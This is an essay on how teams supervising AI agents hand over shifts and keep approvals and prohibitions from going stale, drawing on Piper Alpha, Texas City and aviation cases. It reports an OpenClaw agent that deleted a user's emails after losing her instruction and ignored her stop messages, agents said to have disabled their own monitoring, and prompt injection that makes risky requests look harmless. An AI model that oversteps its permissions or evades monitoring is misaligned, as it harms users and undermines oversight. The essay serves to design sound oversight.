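On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance, and the night shift had begun to fill a tall distillation tower with liquid. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the operator in charge of the filling left about an hour before his shift ended. The single-line log entry recorded only that the crew had brought some liquid into the unit. It omitted how full the tower was, which equipment the night shift had filled and which steps remained.

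The colleague who stayed until the shift change had not done the filling himself and could add little. The day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and received no briefing from the night shift. Later that morning, the day crew pumped more liquid into the tower and let none out for almost three hours. The level gauge could not measure a level that high and wrongly showed it falling. The tower overflowed, liquid and vapour shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire.

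A better handoff might not have prevented the explosion. An alarm had failed, the day shift's control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and BP had placed temporary offices dangerously close to the unit. But if the incoming shift had known exactly how much liquid was already in the tower, it could have questioned the gauge more easily. When an instrument is broken, the previous shift's account may be the only independent evidence of what is happening in the equipment.

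On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone flying for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot moved control from one console to another, with no change of shift. The ground station had two almost identical consoles, and a colleague had been using the second to operate the camera. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the second one. Each console has a lever that controls the engine when the console is flying the drone and adjusts the camera when it is not. The lever on the second console was in a position that cut off the fuel once that console took over the flying.

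The engine stopped, and the drone crashed without injuring anyone. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on both consoles before transferring control, but he did not follow it. The NTSB cited his failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the ground station as part of the probable cause. It also criticised the agency for not fixing earlier console freezes.

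At Nogales, control switched instantly from one console to another, and nobody had checked a setting that came with it. Supervisors of software agents could make the same mistake. Suppose a supervisor, while testing an agent, sets a workstation to approve routine file deletions automatically. A colleague who takes over at that workstation may assume that every deletion still needs manual approval. The two should compare such settings before the incoming supervisor's approval rights become active, just as the pilot should have compared the levers.

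### A handoff for the firm with 60 agents

The departing supervisors at the firm have judged about 480 requests between them. Most need no mention, because the agents have finished the work and the logs record it. The incoming shift needs to know about anything that is unfinished, unusual or still in force:

| Item | What the record should contain | Example at 6 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks running | Progress, next risky step, whether the agent can stop safely | Agent 14 is moving a customer database and should finish at 7:20. Stopping it halfway would lose orders. |
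| Open requests | What the supervisor has checked, what is missing, how long it can wait | Agent 31 wants to delete old test files. Their owner has not replied. It can wait until noon. |
| Approvals in force | Who gave it, what it covers, the reason, the conditions, when it ends | Agent 9 may restart the payment service without asking while the login service is unstable, until 8 a.m. at the latest. |
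| Prohibitions in force | What is forbidden, why, who may lift it | No agent may change invoices until the head of finance confirms that the monthly accounts are closed. |
| Recent anomalies | What happened, possible explanations, what would make it more serious | Agent 22 requested the same access three times after refusals. If it tries through another agent, suspend it. |
| Changes to the agents | New models, tools, instructions or permissions, and who has trained on them | Five agents switched to a new model at 2 a.m. Only two supervisors on the morning shift may judge their requests. |

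The conditions on an approval are as important as the approval itself. If the outgoing shift records only that agent 9 may restart the payment service, the morning shift cannot tell that the approval should end when the login service recovers. The reason for a prohibition is just as important, because a supervisor who does not know why a rule exists may lift it when someone complains. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a night shift that did not know about unfinished maintenance started a pump that should have stayed off.

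The handoff record has to be written, because small losses compound. Suppose supervisors hand over only by word of mouth, each important fact has a 95 percent chance of being passed on at each handoff, and nobody rediscovers a lost fact. With three handoffs a day, a fact has an 86 percent chance of surviving one day and a 34 percent chance of surviving a week. A shared record that supervisors update during the shift prevents these losses from compounding, because each shift can read the original entry instead of relying on the previous shift's memory of it.

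The supervisors can then use the conversation for what is hard to write down, such as a suspicion about an agent that has done nothing clearly wrong. At the I-PASS pace of two and a half minutes per patient, a supervisor would need 25 minutes to discuss ten agents. But if only two or three need discussion, about 15 minutes should be enough for those, the shared items and a short review. A 15-minute overlap for 18 shifts a day adds up to about 1,640 hours a year, roughly the working time of one extra employee.

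The firm should hand over its six seats one at a time, so that the other five supervisors can keep up with the agents and someone who knows the night's events is always in the room. If all six seats changed at once, all 12 supervisors would be talking while about 15 new requests arrived in 15 minutes. Those requests need an hour of work in total, and six supervisors with two spare hours between them in each hour would take about half an hour to clear them. The FAA likewise advises extra care when several controllers change places together.

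Before the shift change, the incoming supervisor should read the record, look at the queue and check the workstation's settings. After talking with the departing supervisor, they should summarise the main risks in their own words and then announce that they have taken over. The access system should transfer the approval rights at that moment, rather than at a scheduled time such as 6 a.m. The departing supervisor then stays for a few minutes to watch. If the incoming supervisor is late, someone already on duty has to explicitly take over so that ten agents are never left unsupervised.

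### AI-written summaries

A language model could write much of this record. It can read every log entry from the night in seconds, but a supervisor at the end of a shift may remember only the last few hours. Patterson and colleagues thought automated logs were useful only as a supplement to conversation, partly because the logs of 2004 could not pick out significant changes or urgent priorities. Modern language models can, so that part of the objection is out of date.

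The closest evidence again comes from hospitals. Vince Hartman and colleagues (2024) had a language model write notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward. Doctors rated these notes slightly lower than physicians' notes, at 4.04 versus 4.36 out of five for usefulness and 4.06 versus 4.50 for safety. Christopher Williams and colleagues (2025) compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated their overall quality similarly, but found an average of 2.9 errors in each AI summary and 1.8 in each physician summary. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete.

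In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee found that language models' summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to turn a limited finding into a general one. A model that made the same mistake in a handoff could write a summary that reads well but omits a condition on an approval. For example, it could shorten "agent 9 may restart the payment service while the login service is unstable" to "agent 9 may restart the payment service".

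These studies tested models that are now well behind the best available, so summaries from the best current models probably contain fewer errors. None of the three studies replaced handoff conversations with AI summaries and measured the resulting harm. Even an accurate summary might not do everything a conversation does.

If an AI replaced the handover conversation, the incoming supervisor could still ask questions. For questions about what the agents did, the AI may well be better than a tired colleague, because it would have the whole log and could answer as many questions as needed. But it can't report a suspicion that the departing supervisor never wrote down, and it can't accept or give up responsibility. The firm could reduce the first problem by having supervisors dictate a short note whenever something bothers them. Two people would still need to agree on who is in charge.

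Letting the agents report on themselves is also risky. If an agent misunderstands a task, its account of the night may repeat the misunderstanding, and a summariser built on the same model may not catch the error. The firm should use a separate model to draft the summary from the system logs, with each statement linked to the log entry that supports it. The model should copy approvals and prohibitions word for word from the permission system. The departing supervisor should correct the draft before the handover conversation, while they still remember what happened.

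The firm could test how well this works by planting five harmless facts in each supervisor's shift, such as an invented maintenance notice, and asking the incoming supervisor about them ten minutes after the handoff. A random half of the handoffs would use a record drafted by AI, and the rest would use one written by the departing supervisor. Both groups would also include a conversation. Eighteen handoffs a day would give 45 answers for each method, so two weeks should be enough to detect a difference between 80 and 90 percent correct, even though one bad handoff can lose several facts. The firm could try handoffs without any conversation in a simulation, where mistakes can't cause real damage such as a deleted database.

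## How an approval outlives the reasons for it

When a shift ends, some of its approvals are still in force. At the firm with 60 agents, for example, agent 9 has permission to restart the payment service until 8 a.m. because the login service is unstable. If the login service recovers at 4 a.m. and nobody withdraws the permission, agent 9 keeps it for four more hours without a good reason. The approval is then stale, meaning it is still in force although a condition it rested on no longer holds.

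### The five elements of an approval

A complete approval has five elements: who gave it, for which action, on what facts, under which conditions, and until when. An approval can go stale because of any of them.

| Element | Agent 9's approval | How it can go stale |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | The night supervisor | The supervisor loses authority over payments |
| Action | Restarting the payment service | The agent starts restarting the database behind the service too |
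| Facts | A restart takes ten seconds and loses no payments | A sale begins, and each restart now interrupts hundreds of purchases |
| Conditions | The login service is unstable | The login service recovers |
| End | 8 a.m. | It is 8:30 and the software has not withdrawn the permission |

An approver expects that conditions may change but takes facts for granted. The night supervisor knew that the login service might recover, so they made its instability a condition of the approval. They assumed that a restart loses no payments, and probably never wrote that down. The next shift can check whether the login service is still unstable, but it would have to guess that the approval also depended on restarts losing no payments.

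An action can also grow in small steps that each seem to follow from the last. If restarting the payment service fails because the database has frozen, an agent may treat restarting the database as part of the same job. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions to permit more than was intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

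An approval should stay in force after the approver's shift ends, because the approver gave it on the firm's behalf. Otherwise the firm would have to renew every approval at every shift change. But somebody on duty has to know about the approval and take responsibility for it. If the approver loses the authority to give such approvals, for instance because the firm withdrew their certificate after a series of bad decisions, the firm should review everything they approved that is still in force.

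A system update can undermine several elements of an approval. Suppose the old model restarted the payment service only after five failed logins, and the new one restarts it after the first. The approval's wording still covers these restarts, but the supervisor agreed to occasional ones and they now happen every few minutes. If the firm changes its model every three months, any approval older than that is based on experience with a different system.

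The older an approval is, the more time the facts behind it have had to change. If an approval rests on three facts, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of ceasing to be true, the chance that at least one has failed is about 1 percent after four hours, 40 percent after a week and 88 percent after 30 days. Real rates vary enormously, but an approval that was sound when it was given can become unreliable within weeks, even if each fact is quite stable.

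### A database change at 02:00

At 21:30, agent 27 requests permission to merge duplicate customer records in a live database. The merge overwrites the originals, so the firm can undo it only with a backup. The evening supervisor reads the plan and approves it with the comment "provided tonight's backup completes". The agent schedules the merge for 02:00, when few customers are online.

At 22:40 the backup fails because its disk is full. The backup software sends a message to the storage team, who will read it in the morning. The firm hands over its six seats one at a time, and this supervisor's handoff is at 23:00. The two supervisors go through the open requests, which no longer include agent 27's because the evening supervisor has already approved it. At 02:00 the agent finds its request marked "granted" and merges the records. The latest backup is now a day old, so if the merge is faulty,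 restoring the backup would wipe out a day of orders.

The evening supervisor set the right condition, and the agent did have an approval. The trouble is that the software recorded the decision in a status field and the condition in a comment, and the agent relied on the field. Better records or a better question could have prevented the merge at four points:

| Time | Record or question | What it would have done |
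|---|---|---|
| 21:30 | A status of "waiting for backup", which changes to "granted" only when the backup completes | Stopped the agent from acting on the approval |
| 22:40 | A list of the approvals that depend on each backup | Sent the failure message to a supervisor as well as the storage team |
| 23:00 | "What have you approved that has not happened yet, and what does it depend on?" | Led the incoming supervisor to look up the backup |
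| 02:00 | A check for tonight's backup immediately before the merge | Stopped the merge, however late the backup failed |

The question at 23:00 is the easiest remedy because it needs no new software. It has to be about unused approvals, since the departing supervisor would truthfully answer "No" to "Is anything still open?" But it works here only because the backup had already failed. If the backup had been due to finish at midnight, the departing supervisor could only have passed on the condition, and someone would have had to remember it three hours later.

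The check at 02:00 is the strongest because it happens right before the action. Software can do it for a condition like this one, which depends only on whether a backup exists. For a condition such as "unless the customer objects", a person may have to read the customer's emails. In that case, the agent should ask the night supervisor for revalidation, which means that someone now responsible checks again whether the approval should continue. This would take about four minutes at the firm's usual pace.

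### When a prohibition gets lost

The opposite failure is to lose a prohibition, so that the system does something it is forbidden to do. Suppose the night shift has not heard about the ban on changing invoices before the monthly accounts are closed. When an agent requests permission to correct an invoice, the supervisor thinks the request is harmless and grants it. Unlike a stale approval, this one was wrong from the start, because the supervisor did not know about the ban.

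Lost prohibitions are harder to find than stale approvals. A supervisor can list the approvals in force and question each one, but nobody has a list of the prohibitions that people forgot to write down. If the firm loses its record of an approval, the agent asks again and a supervisor spends four minutes on the request, but if it loses a prohibition, the agent can take the prohibited action without asking.

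A condition on an approval is a limited prohibition. Agent 27 had approval to merge the records, but not without a backup. Once that condition was no longer visible, an unconditional approval remained.

The worst known example of a lost prohibition is the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. The fire left little physical evidence, so his account of the first explosion rests largely on witnesses and describes what most likely happened. *Piper Alpha Case History* (Center for Chemical Process Safety, 2005) summarises his findings.

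Piper Alpha had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a highly flammable mixture of light hydrocarbons. The crew had taken pump A out of service for an overhaul that had not yet begun. Fitters had also removed the pump's relief valve, which protects against excessive pressure, to test it. Each job had its own permit to work, a written, time-limited authorisation for hazardous work.

According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the fitters finished the test but had no lifting equipment to put the valve back. They left a metal plate over the open pipe and suspended the permit until the next day. Their supervisor returned the permit to the control room without telling the operations staff the state of the work. At the shift change, the crews discussed the work on the pump but not the valve, and neither the control-room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve. The two permits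 did not refer to each other, and one was probably in the control room and the other in the safety office.

Pump B stopped at about 21:45 and would not restart. Without a working pump, the crew faced a shutdown of the platform. They knew that pump A was out of service but that its overhaul had not begun. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* points out that it was therefore not unreasonable to consider restarting pump A. The crew did not know that its relief valve was missing, and they could not easily see the plate from the pump. When they started pump A, condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. The explosions and fires killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

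Suspending the permit ended the fitters' permission to work on the valve, but the pump still had to stay off because the pipe remained open. "Suspended" described the paperwork, much as "granted" described agent 27's request, and the next shift could not learn the condition of the equipment from either word. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* adds that a permit expressly forbade anyone to start pump A, but the Center for Chemical Process Safety's summary omits this. If the detail is right, somebody had written the prohibition down, but the night shift never saw it.

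With better habits, people would probably have caught the problem even using the same forms. The procedure required the fitters' supervisors to return permits in person to the responsible operator, but they often left them on the control-room desk. Operators often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the site. Cullen found that people "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded" the procedure. Managers did not check the system themselves and assumed it worked because they heard no complaints. They had reason to doubt this, since the company had already pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death to which a permit failure had contributed.

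The lost prohibition explains the first explosion better than it explains the number of deaths. Other platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down, and their pipelines kept feeding the fire in the meantime. Smoke killed 81 people in the living quarters as they waited for instructions. Still, the pump would probably have stayed off if someone had mentioned the valve at the shift change.

### A clearance forgotten in 37 seconds

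People can also forget an approval during a shift. The evening supervisor at the firm might have missed the failed backup even if they had stayed, because they would have judged about a dozen other requests between 21:30 and 22:40, and a message about a full disk would not have reminded them of agent 27.

NTSB's *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991) describes a much faster case at Los Angeles on 1 February 1991. At 18:04:44, a controller told a Skywest commuter plane to taxi onto runway 24 left and wait there, because other aircraft were going to cross the runway further along. One of them had left her radio frequency by mistake, and she called it several times before it answered. At 18:05:16 she cleared it to cross and added that traffic would hold in position, so she still knew the Skywest plane was on the runway. Thirty-seven seconds later,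 she cleared a USAir Boeing 737 to land on the same runway.

The 737 hit the waiting plane about a minute after that. By the NTSB's count, 34 people died.

The Skywest crew's clearance to wait on the runway had no end time. It depended on the controller keeping other aircraft off the runway, and it became stale 69 seconds later, when she cleared the 737 to land. The landing clearance was wrong from the start because it assumed an empty runway. The same controller gave both clearances, so the information could not have been lost in a handoff.

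The NTSB concluded that the controller forgot the Skywest plane because the missing aircraft had taken up her attention. Each flight had a paper strip with its details, and a colleague had misfiled the strip for another commuter plane of the same type, which was on a taxiway near the runway. The controller had a strip for the Skywest plane and could see a plane that looked right, so she mistook the one on the taxiway for Skywest. When that plane's crew reported ready for takeoff, she began looking for its strip instead of scanning the runway.

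Her workload was only moderate, and the NTSB considered the tower adequately staffed. The board put most of the blame on the tower's management and the FAA. National standards required the ground controller, who directs aircraft on the taxiways, to mark each strip and pass it on. The Los Angeles tower had dropped this step to save the ground controllers work, which removed a check by a second person who might have noticed the missing strip. The NTSB thought it unrealistic to expect anyone working in a busy tower never to make a mistake.

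The ground radar display at the controller's position was out of service, but the NTSB believed that a working one probably would not have prevented the accident. The controller thought the runway was clear and had no particular reason to look for a plane at that spot. A list of approvals in force has the same limitation, because a supervisor who is sure that nothing is outstanding may not open it.

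Both crews were on the same radio frequency, so the Skywest pilots could in principle have heard the controller clear the 737 to land. The NTSB recommended that pilots get more training in listening for such conflicts. A software agent could make a similar check if it could see other agents' approvals. For example, agent 27 could look for any approval that lets another agent change the same database at 02:00.

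### Requests that wait for months

Many agents now run on software that lets them pause for approval and continue much later. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes several ways to do this, including one where the typical wait for a decision is "months or years" and the agent does not have to keep running in the meantime. This is convenient when the person who must sign is on holiday. But if there are three shift changes a day, a request that waits three months passes through about 270 shift changes.

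In the guide's example, a program checks an expense claim, waits up to seven days for a decision, and then processes the claim without checking it again. The seven-day limit applies to how long the request can wait, not to how long the facts behind it remain true.

This does little harm in the example, because the only check is that the amount is above zero. But suppose a developer copies the pattern for database changes and puts the backup check in the first step. A supervisor could then approve a change on the sixth day based on a backup check from the first.

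The guide also suggests a permanent log of decisions. Each entry records the task number, whether the person approved or rejected the task, who they were, when they decided and, optionally, why. The facts and conditions an approval depends on appear only if someone types them into the reason field, and there is no field for when the approval ends. An investigator could use the log to find out who approved agent 27's merge, but the night supervisor would learn little from it about whether the merge should go ahead.

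Another Cloudflare method is for agents that write and run their own code. The software pauses the code just before it uses a tool that needs approval, and records the exact action and its details. This keeps the action's scope from growing while it waits for approval, which is an advantage over a loosely worded permission.

After the approval, the software reruns the same code from the beginning. It reuses the recorded results of steps that had already finished, so that the agent does not, for instance, send the same email twice. But if one of those steps looked up the backup, the code would presumably get the old answer. A developer who wants a fresh answer has to put the lookup after the approval.

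### Approvals for a whole session

Some agents let a user approve a type of action once and don't ask again. According to Claude Code's documentation in 2025, permission to change files lasted until the end of the session, while permission to run a command lasted permanently within the same project.

Letting a permission last "until the end of the session" is sensible for a programmer who closes the program at the end of the day, because they are there the whole time and usually remember giving it. An always-on agent may keep one session open for weeks, so the permission can stay in force under dozens of supervisors who never gave it. Those supervisors may not know about it, because the agent no longer asks for approval.

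Another weakness of permanently approving a command is that the approval covers the command's name, while other people can change what the command does. A supervisor who lets an agent run a project's test script in March has also permitted whatever somebody adds to that script in June, because the agent still runs the same command.

### An instruction lost from memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long-running agent nears this limit, its software may replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a prohibition, the agent continues working without that prohibition.

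Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, reported that this happened to her in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

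The agent then set about clearing out Yue's old emails. She sent it several messages over about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that she had to intervene physically to stop it and that it deleted hundreds of emails. But AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them.

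Yue's own explanation is compaction. That plausibly explains why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored the new messages she sent later. This suggests a separate fault, perhaps that the agent did not process new messages until it had finished its current task.

The test inbox gave her false confidence because it was too small to trigger compaction. A deployer could make the same mistake by testing an agent for an hour and then running it for a month. Suppose the agent's software compacts its memory ten times a day, and each compaction has a 99 percent chance of preserving a given instruction. The instruction then has about an even chance of lasting a week. Supervisors can lose facts at shift changes in a similar way, but an agent can lose its instructions many times during a single shift.

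It matters where a prohibition is stored. Yue's existed only in the conversation, so it disappeared when that part of the conversation did. If the email account itself had required her approval for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even after it lost the instruction.

### How often approvals go stale

There is little direct evidence of stale approvals passing from one shift to the next in deployed AI agents. Yue's case is real and recent, but it involved a lost prohibition and a single user, with no change of shift. Cloudflare's guide shows that a request can wait through hundreds of shifts, but not how often anyone acts on one after the reasons for it no longer apply. The database example is invented. The idea that stale approvals will be a common problem for teams supervising agents is therefore mostly an inference from cases in other fields, such as the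 permits on Piper Alpha and the clearances at Los Angeles.

The inference is reasonable, because an approval recorded only as "granted" can mislead a software agent as easily as a suspended permit misled the night shift on Piper Alpha. But an agent can look up a backup in less than a second, while the night shift would have had to find a second permit in another office. Stale approvals may therefore be common only in carelessly designed systems.

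A deployer can measure how common stale approvals are in its own system. Suppose the 60 agents act on their approvals after ten minutes on average. A supervisor who approves about ten requests an hour then leaves one or two unused approvals at the end of a shift, or about 30 a day across the firm's 18 handoffs. For a month, someone could check each of these just before the agent uses it and record whether every fact and condition still holds. At five minutes each, the checks would take two and a half hours a day. If none of the month's 900 approvals were stale, the firm could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 300. It would have to check its standing approvals separately, because there are fewer of them and they have had much longer to go stale.

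## Rules that make approvals expire

A deployer can get rid of many stale approvals by making approvals expire unless somebody renews them. Other fields end approvals at a set time, when the next shift does not take them over, when a condition they depend on fails, or when the person responsible for them leaves. Each of these rules leaves in force some stale approvals that another would end, so a deployer will usually need more than one.

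### Ending at a set time

American hospitals may restrain a violent patient only on the order of a doctor or another licensed practitioner. Under eCFR's *Condition of participation*, the federal rule on patients' rights as it stood in July 2026, the order expires after four hours for adults, two hours for patients aged 9 to 17, and one hour for younger children. A practitioner can renew the order for up to 24 hours in total, but must then see and assess the patient before writing a new one. The rule bans standing orders for restraint and orders that staff can use "as needed".

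Staff must also end the restraint as early as possible, even if the order's four hours aren't up. Agent 9's permission to restart the payment service until 8 a.m. needs the same rule. Otherwise, a supervisor who sees "8 a.m." may leave the permission in place after the login service has recovered.

The hospital rule has gaps. A qualified person must evaluate a violent patient face to face within an hour of the start, but federal guidance does not require repeating that evaluation each time a practitioner renews the order. For patients who are not violent, each hospital chooses its own renewal interval.

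Air traffic controllers use much shorter limits. A pilot leaving an airport without a control tower may receive a clearance that is void unless the aircraft takes off by a given time. In a typical example from Flying's *Is Busting a Void Time A BIG Deal?*, a controller issues the clearance at 16:20 and it becomes void at 16:30. A pilot who has not taken off by then must tell the controller what they intend to do by 16:40. FAA's *Section 2. Departure Procedures* explains that controllers use such limits to keep departing aircraft apart from other traffic. If a pilot does not make contact within 30 minutes of the void time, controllers treat the aircraft as overdue and start search and rescue.

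The duty to report is as useful as the time limit, because a controller who hears nothing can't tell whether the pilot took off. A supervisor has the same problem when an approval expires. The agent should report whether it acted, so the next shift doesn't have to guess.

A similar mechanism in software is the access token, a piece of data that a program presents to prove it has permission. Developers often make tokens expire within an hour or so, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. But many programs automatically fetch a new token when the old one runs out, so the approval continues without anyone reconsidering the reasons for it. Microsoft's "access packages" are closer to an expiring approval because they bundle an agent's permissions into a single time-limited grant.

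The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends time-limited credentials that an agent cannot pass on (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It also recommends that organisations have a clear policy for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorised them. The policy should state whether the agent's credentials expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation, but the report does not recommend one option over the others.

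### Ending at the shift change

In the process industries, a job may outlast the shift that authorised it. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?*, guidance from the British safety regulator, advises leaving an unfinished job in a safe state with clear instructions for the next shift. It also warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe. IntelliPERMIT's *Shift handover and the permit to work*, a page from a vendor of permit software, describes two ways to handle the permit. The outgoing shift can close it and the incoming shift can issue a new one, which takes longer but forces a fresh review, or the two shifts can transfer responsibility on the existing permit.

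Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2018), an entry supervisor signs a permit before anyone enters a confined space such as a tank or sewer. If another supervisor takes over, the permit stays in force, but the new supervisor must determine that the work still matches its terms and that conditions inside are still acceptable. The permit names the current supervisor and has a space for the signature of the supervisor who first authorised the entry.

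Under the lockout rule, a mechanic locks a machine's power switch off before repairing it, so that nobody can start the machine. OSHA (2019), the American workplace safety regulator, requires employers to have a specific procedure for shift changes, so that this protection continues when one worker replaces another (29 CFR 1910.147(f)(4)). The employer decides the exact steps.

The State of Connecticut's *Shift or Personnel Changes* describes one such procedure. Everyone first leaves the dangerous area. The departing worker then removes their lock under supervision, and the arriving worker immediately attaches their own. If several workers are changing over, they swap locks one at a time. The machine is briefly unlocked during each swap, which is a good reason to clear the area first.

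A lock is a prohibition, so it should stay on if a handoff goes wrong. An approval should lapse unless someone takes it over. If the firm with 60 agents follows both rules, anything the supervisors forget at a shift change leaves an agent with too little permission instead of too much, which usually only causes a delay.

The firm's software could show each incoming supervisor a queue of the approvals in force and require them to accept, change or end each one. Suppose the firm has 120 standing approvals, or 20 for each of its six seats. Reviewing 20 approvals properly, at four minutes each, takes 80 minutes, but the shifts overlap for only 15. The supervisor could take responsibility for all 20 during the handoff, review the most dangerous ones immediately and spread the rest over the shift. The software should record acceptance and review separately, so that nobody later mistakes a quick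 acceptance for a careful review.

### Checking the facts just before acting

A time limit on an approval is a guess about how long the facts behind it will stay true. If someone can list those facts, checking them directly is better.

A confined-space permit must list the conditions under which people may enter. Before anyone goes in, someone tests the air for oxygen, then flammable gases, then toxic ones. A sample programme in the rule's appendix treats air with 19.5 percent oxygen or less as deficient, and has workers leave immediately when a gas monitor reaches its alarm setting. The supervisor must cancel the permit if a condition arises that it does not allow, even if hours remain on it.

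The FAA has a similar rule that pilots should never land on a runway that another aircraft occupies, even if they have been cleared to land. The 737 that hit a waiting plane at Los Angeles in 1991 had been cleared to land. The rule only helps pilots who can see the other aircraft in time, so it is not enough on its own.

Whether to approve agent 27's merge of customer records depended on whether that night's backup existed. If such a fact changes at random once a day on average, an approval given at 21:30 has about a 17 percent chance of being out of date by 02:00. If software checks the fact one minute before the merge, the chance of a change in between is about 0.07 percent.

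The agent should not perform this check itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explains why in its guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. If the language model judging a request's risk has also read the untrusted content behind it, an attacker can plant text in that content to make the request look harmless. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules determine the final risk classification. An agent might likewise believe a message claiming the backup succeeded, so ordinary code should query the backup system directly.

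Some work also needs checks after it has started. Under the lockout rule, a worker must verify that a machine has no power before starting a repair. If dangerous pressure or other stored energy could build up again, the checking must continue until the work is finished or the danger has passed. An agent that spends six hours deleting old records could similarly check between batches that the backup still exists.

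These checks cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down. Agent 9's approval also depended on restarts losing no payments, but nobody recorded that condition, so no software would test it. A time limit can catch some changes in unrecorded conditions because it sends the approval back to a person, who may notice that a sale has begun.

### Passing an approval to a named successor

Under the lockout rule, only the worker who put on a lock may normally remove it. If that worker is absent, the employer can remove it under a documented procedure. At a minimum, the employer must verify that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensure that they know the lock is gone before they resume work there.

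Software agents can also outlast the people responsible for them. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a product for managing agents' identities and permissions, requires at least one sponsor for each agent. Microsoft describes the sponsor as a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as whether to keep it. The agent's owner, a technical administrator, handles its setup and credentials.

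Microsoft's documentation is less clear about what happens when a sponsor leaves. *Manage agent identities in your organization* states that the software automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. Elsewhere, Microsoft warns that unless the company has set up additional workflows, nobody is alerted to this transfer and the agent keeps whatever permissions it had. Simform, a software company, reads Microsoft's detailed instructions to mean that the transfer happens only if an administrator has configured it. A deployer can check its own system by removing a test sponsor and seeing who becomes responsible.

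On either reading, a company that has configured nothing can end up with a running agent that nobody knows they are responsible for. Microsoft's workflows reduce this risk by emailing the manager and any cosponsors, then transferring the sponsorship. Newer policies add periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors, according to entradiff, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

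A deployer should ask the successor to accept the agent and review its standing approvals, because emailing the departing sponsor's manager does not show that the manager has read the message or understood the job. Until the successor does both, the agent could continue harmless work but lose its authority to do anything that is hard to undo. The manager may also be the wrong successor, since a manager can know a team's budget without knowing what its agents do.

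A prohibition also needs someone who can lift it after the person responsible for it leaves. If the ban on changing invoices names the head of finance personally and that person resigns, nobody can lift it, and staff will be tempted to work around it. The firm can avoid this by recording the person's post as well as their name.

Sometimes nobody wants to take over an agent. Bengio and colleagues leave the retirement of agents to future research but list what it would involve. The deployer has to revoke the agent's credentials, stop any other agents and background tasks it started, release the computing resources it used, and keep the records an investigator might need.

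### What renewal costs

Approvals that expire sooner have less time to go stale, but supervisors have to review them more often. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate this. It assumes that the grounds for each approval change at random, L times a day on average, and that each approval lasts T days. When an approval expires, a supervisor reviews it and corrects it if necessary.

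The chance that an approval is still sound after t days is e^(−Lt). The average of this over the approval's whole life is (1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT), so the share of its life for which it is stale is:

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−LT)) / (LT)

Reviewing all of the firm's 120 standing approvals once, at four minutes each, takes eight hours. If their grounds change once a day on average, the results are:

| Lifetime | Stale share | Stale at any moment (of 120) | Review work per day |
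|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8% | about 10 | 48 hours |
| 8 hours | 15% | 18 | 24 hours |
| 1 day | 37% | 44 | 8 hours |
| 3 days | 68% | 82 | 2 hours 40 min |
| 1 week | 86% | 103 | 1 hour 9 min |

If approvals expire after eight hours, the reviews occupy one position around the clock, which takes about five employees to staff. If they expire after three days, the reviews take less than three hours a day, but approvals are then out of date for most of the time they are in force.

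The figures in the table depend heavily on the rate of change, and once a day is fast. At the slower rate in the earlier example (three facts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing per hour), an approval that lasts three days is stale for about 10 percent of that time, and one that lasts eight hours is stale for about 1 percent. The firm can estimate the rate from its own reviews. For example, if supervisors find that a third of approvals are stale after one day, the grounds change about 0.4 times a day.

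### When renewal becomes a formality

A serious objection to short approval lifetimes is that supervisors will stop reading what they renew. If the reasons for an approval change slowly, nearly every renewal is correct, and people get used to clicking "renew" much as they get used to approval prompts. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". A careless renewal may do harm, because it puts a recent date and a second name on a stale approval, which the next supervisor may then trust more.

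Suppose the firm in the same illustration uses eight-hour lifetimes, but supervisors notice only half of the stale approvals they review. Approvals are then stale about 34 percent of the time, instead of 15 percent with careful reviews. A careful review once a day does nearly as well, at 37 percent, with a third of the work. The eight-hour reviews would do worse than a careful review every three days only if supervisors missed more than about six of every seven stale approvals. Hasty renewals therefore waste a lot of labour, but they are usually better than leaving approvals alone for days.

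The best reply to the objection is to give approvals different lifetimes, depending on how much damage a stale one could do and whether the firm could undo it. Suppose 20 of the 120 approvals cover actions that the firm cannot undo, such as deleting data. If these last eight hours and the other 100 last three days, reviewing them all takes a little over six hours a day instead of 24. Many of the 100 will be stale at any moment, so this makes sense only if a mistake under one of them is easy to repair. With fewer reviews to do, supervisors would have more reason to read each approval.

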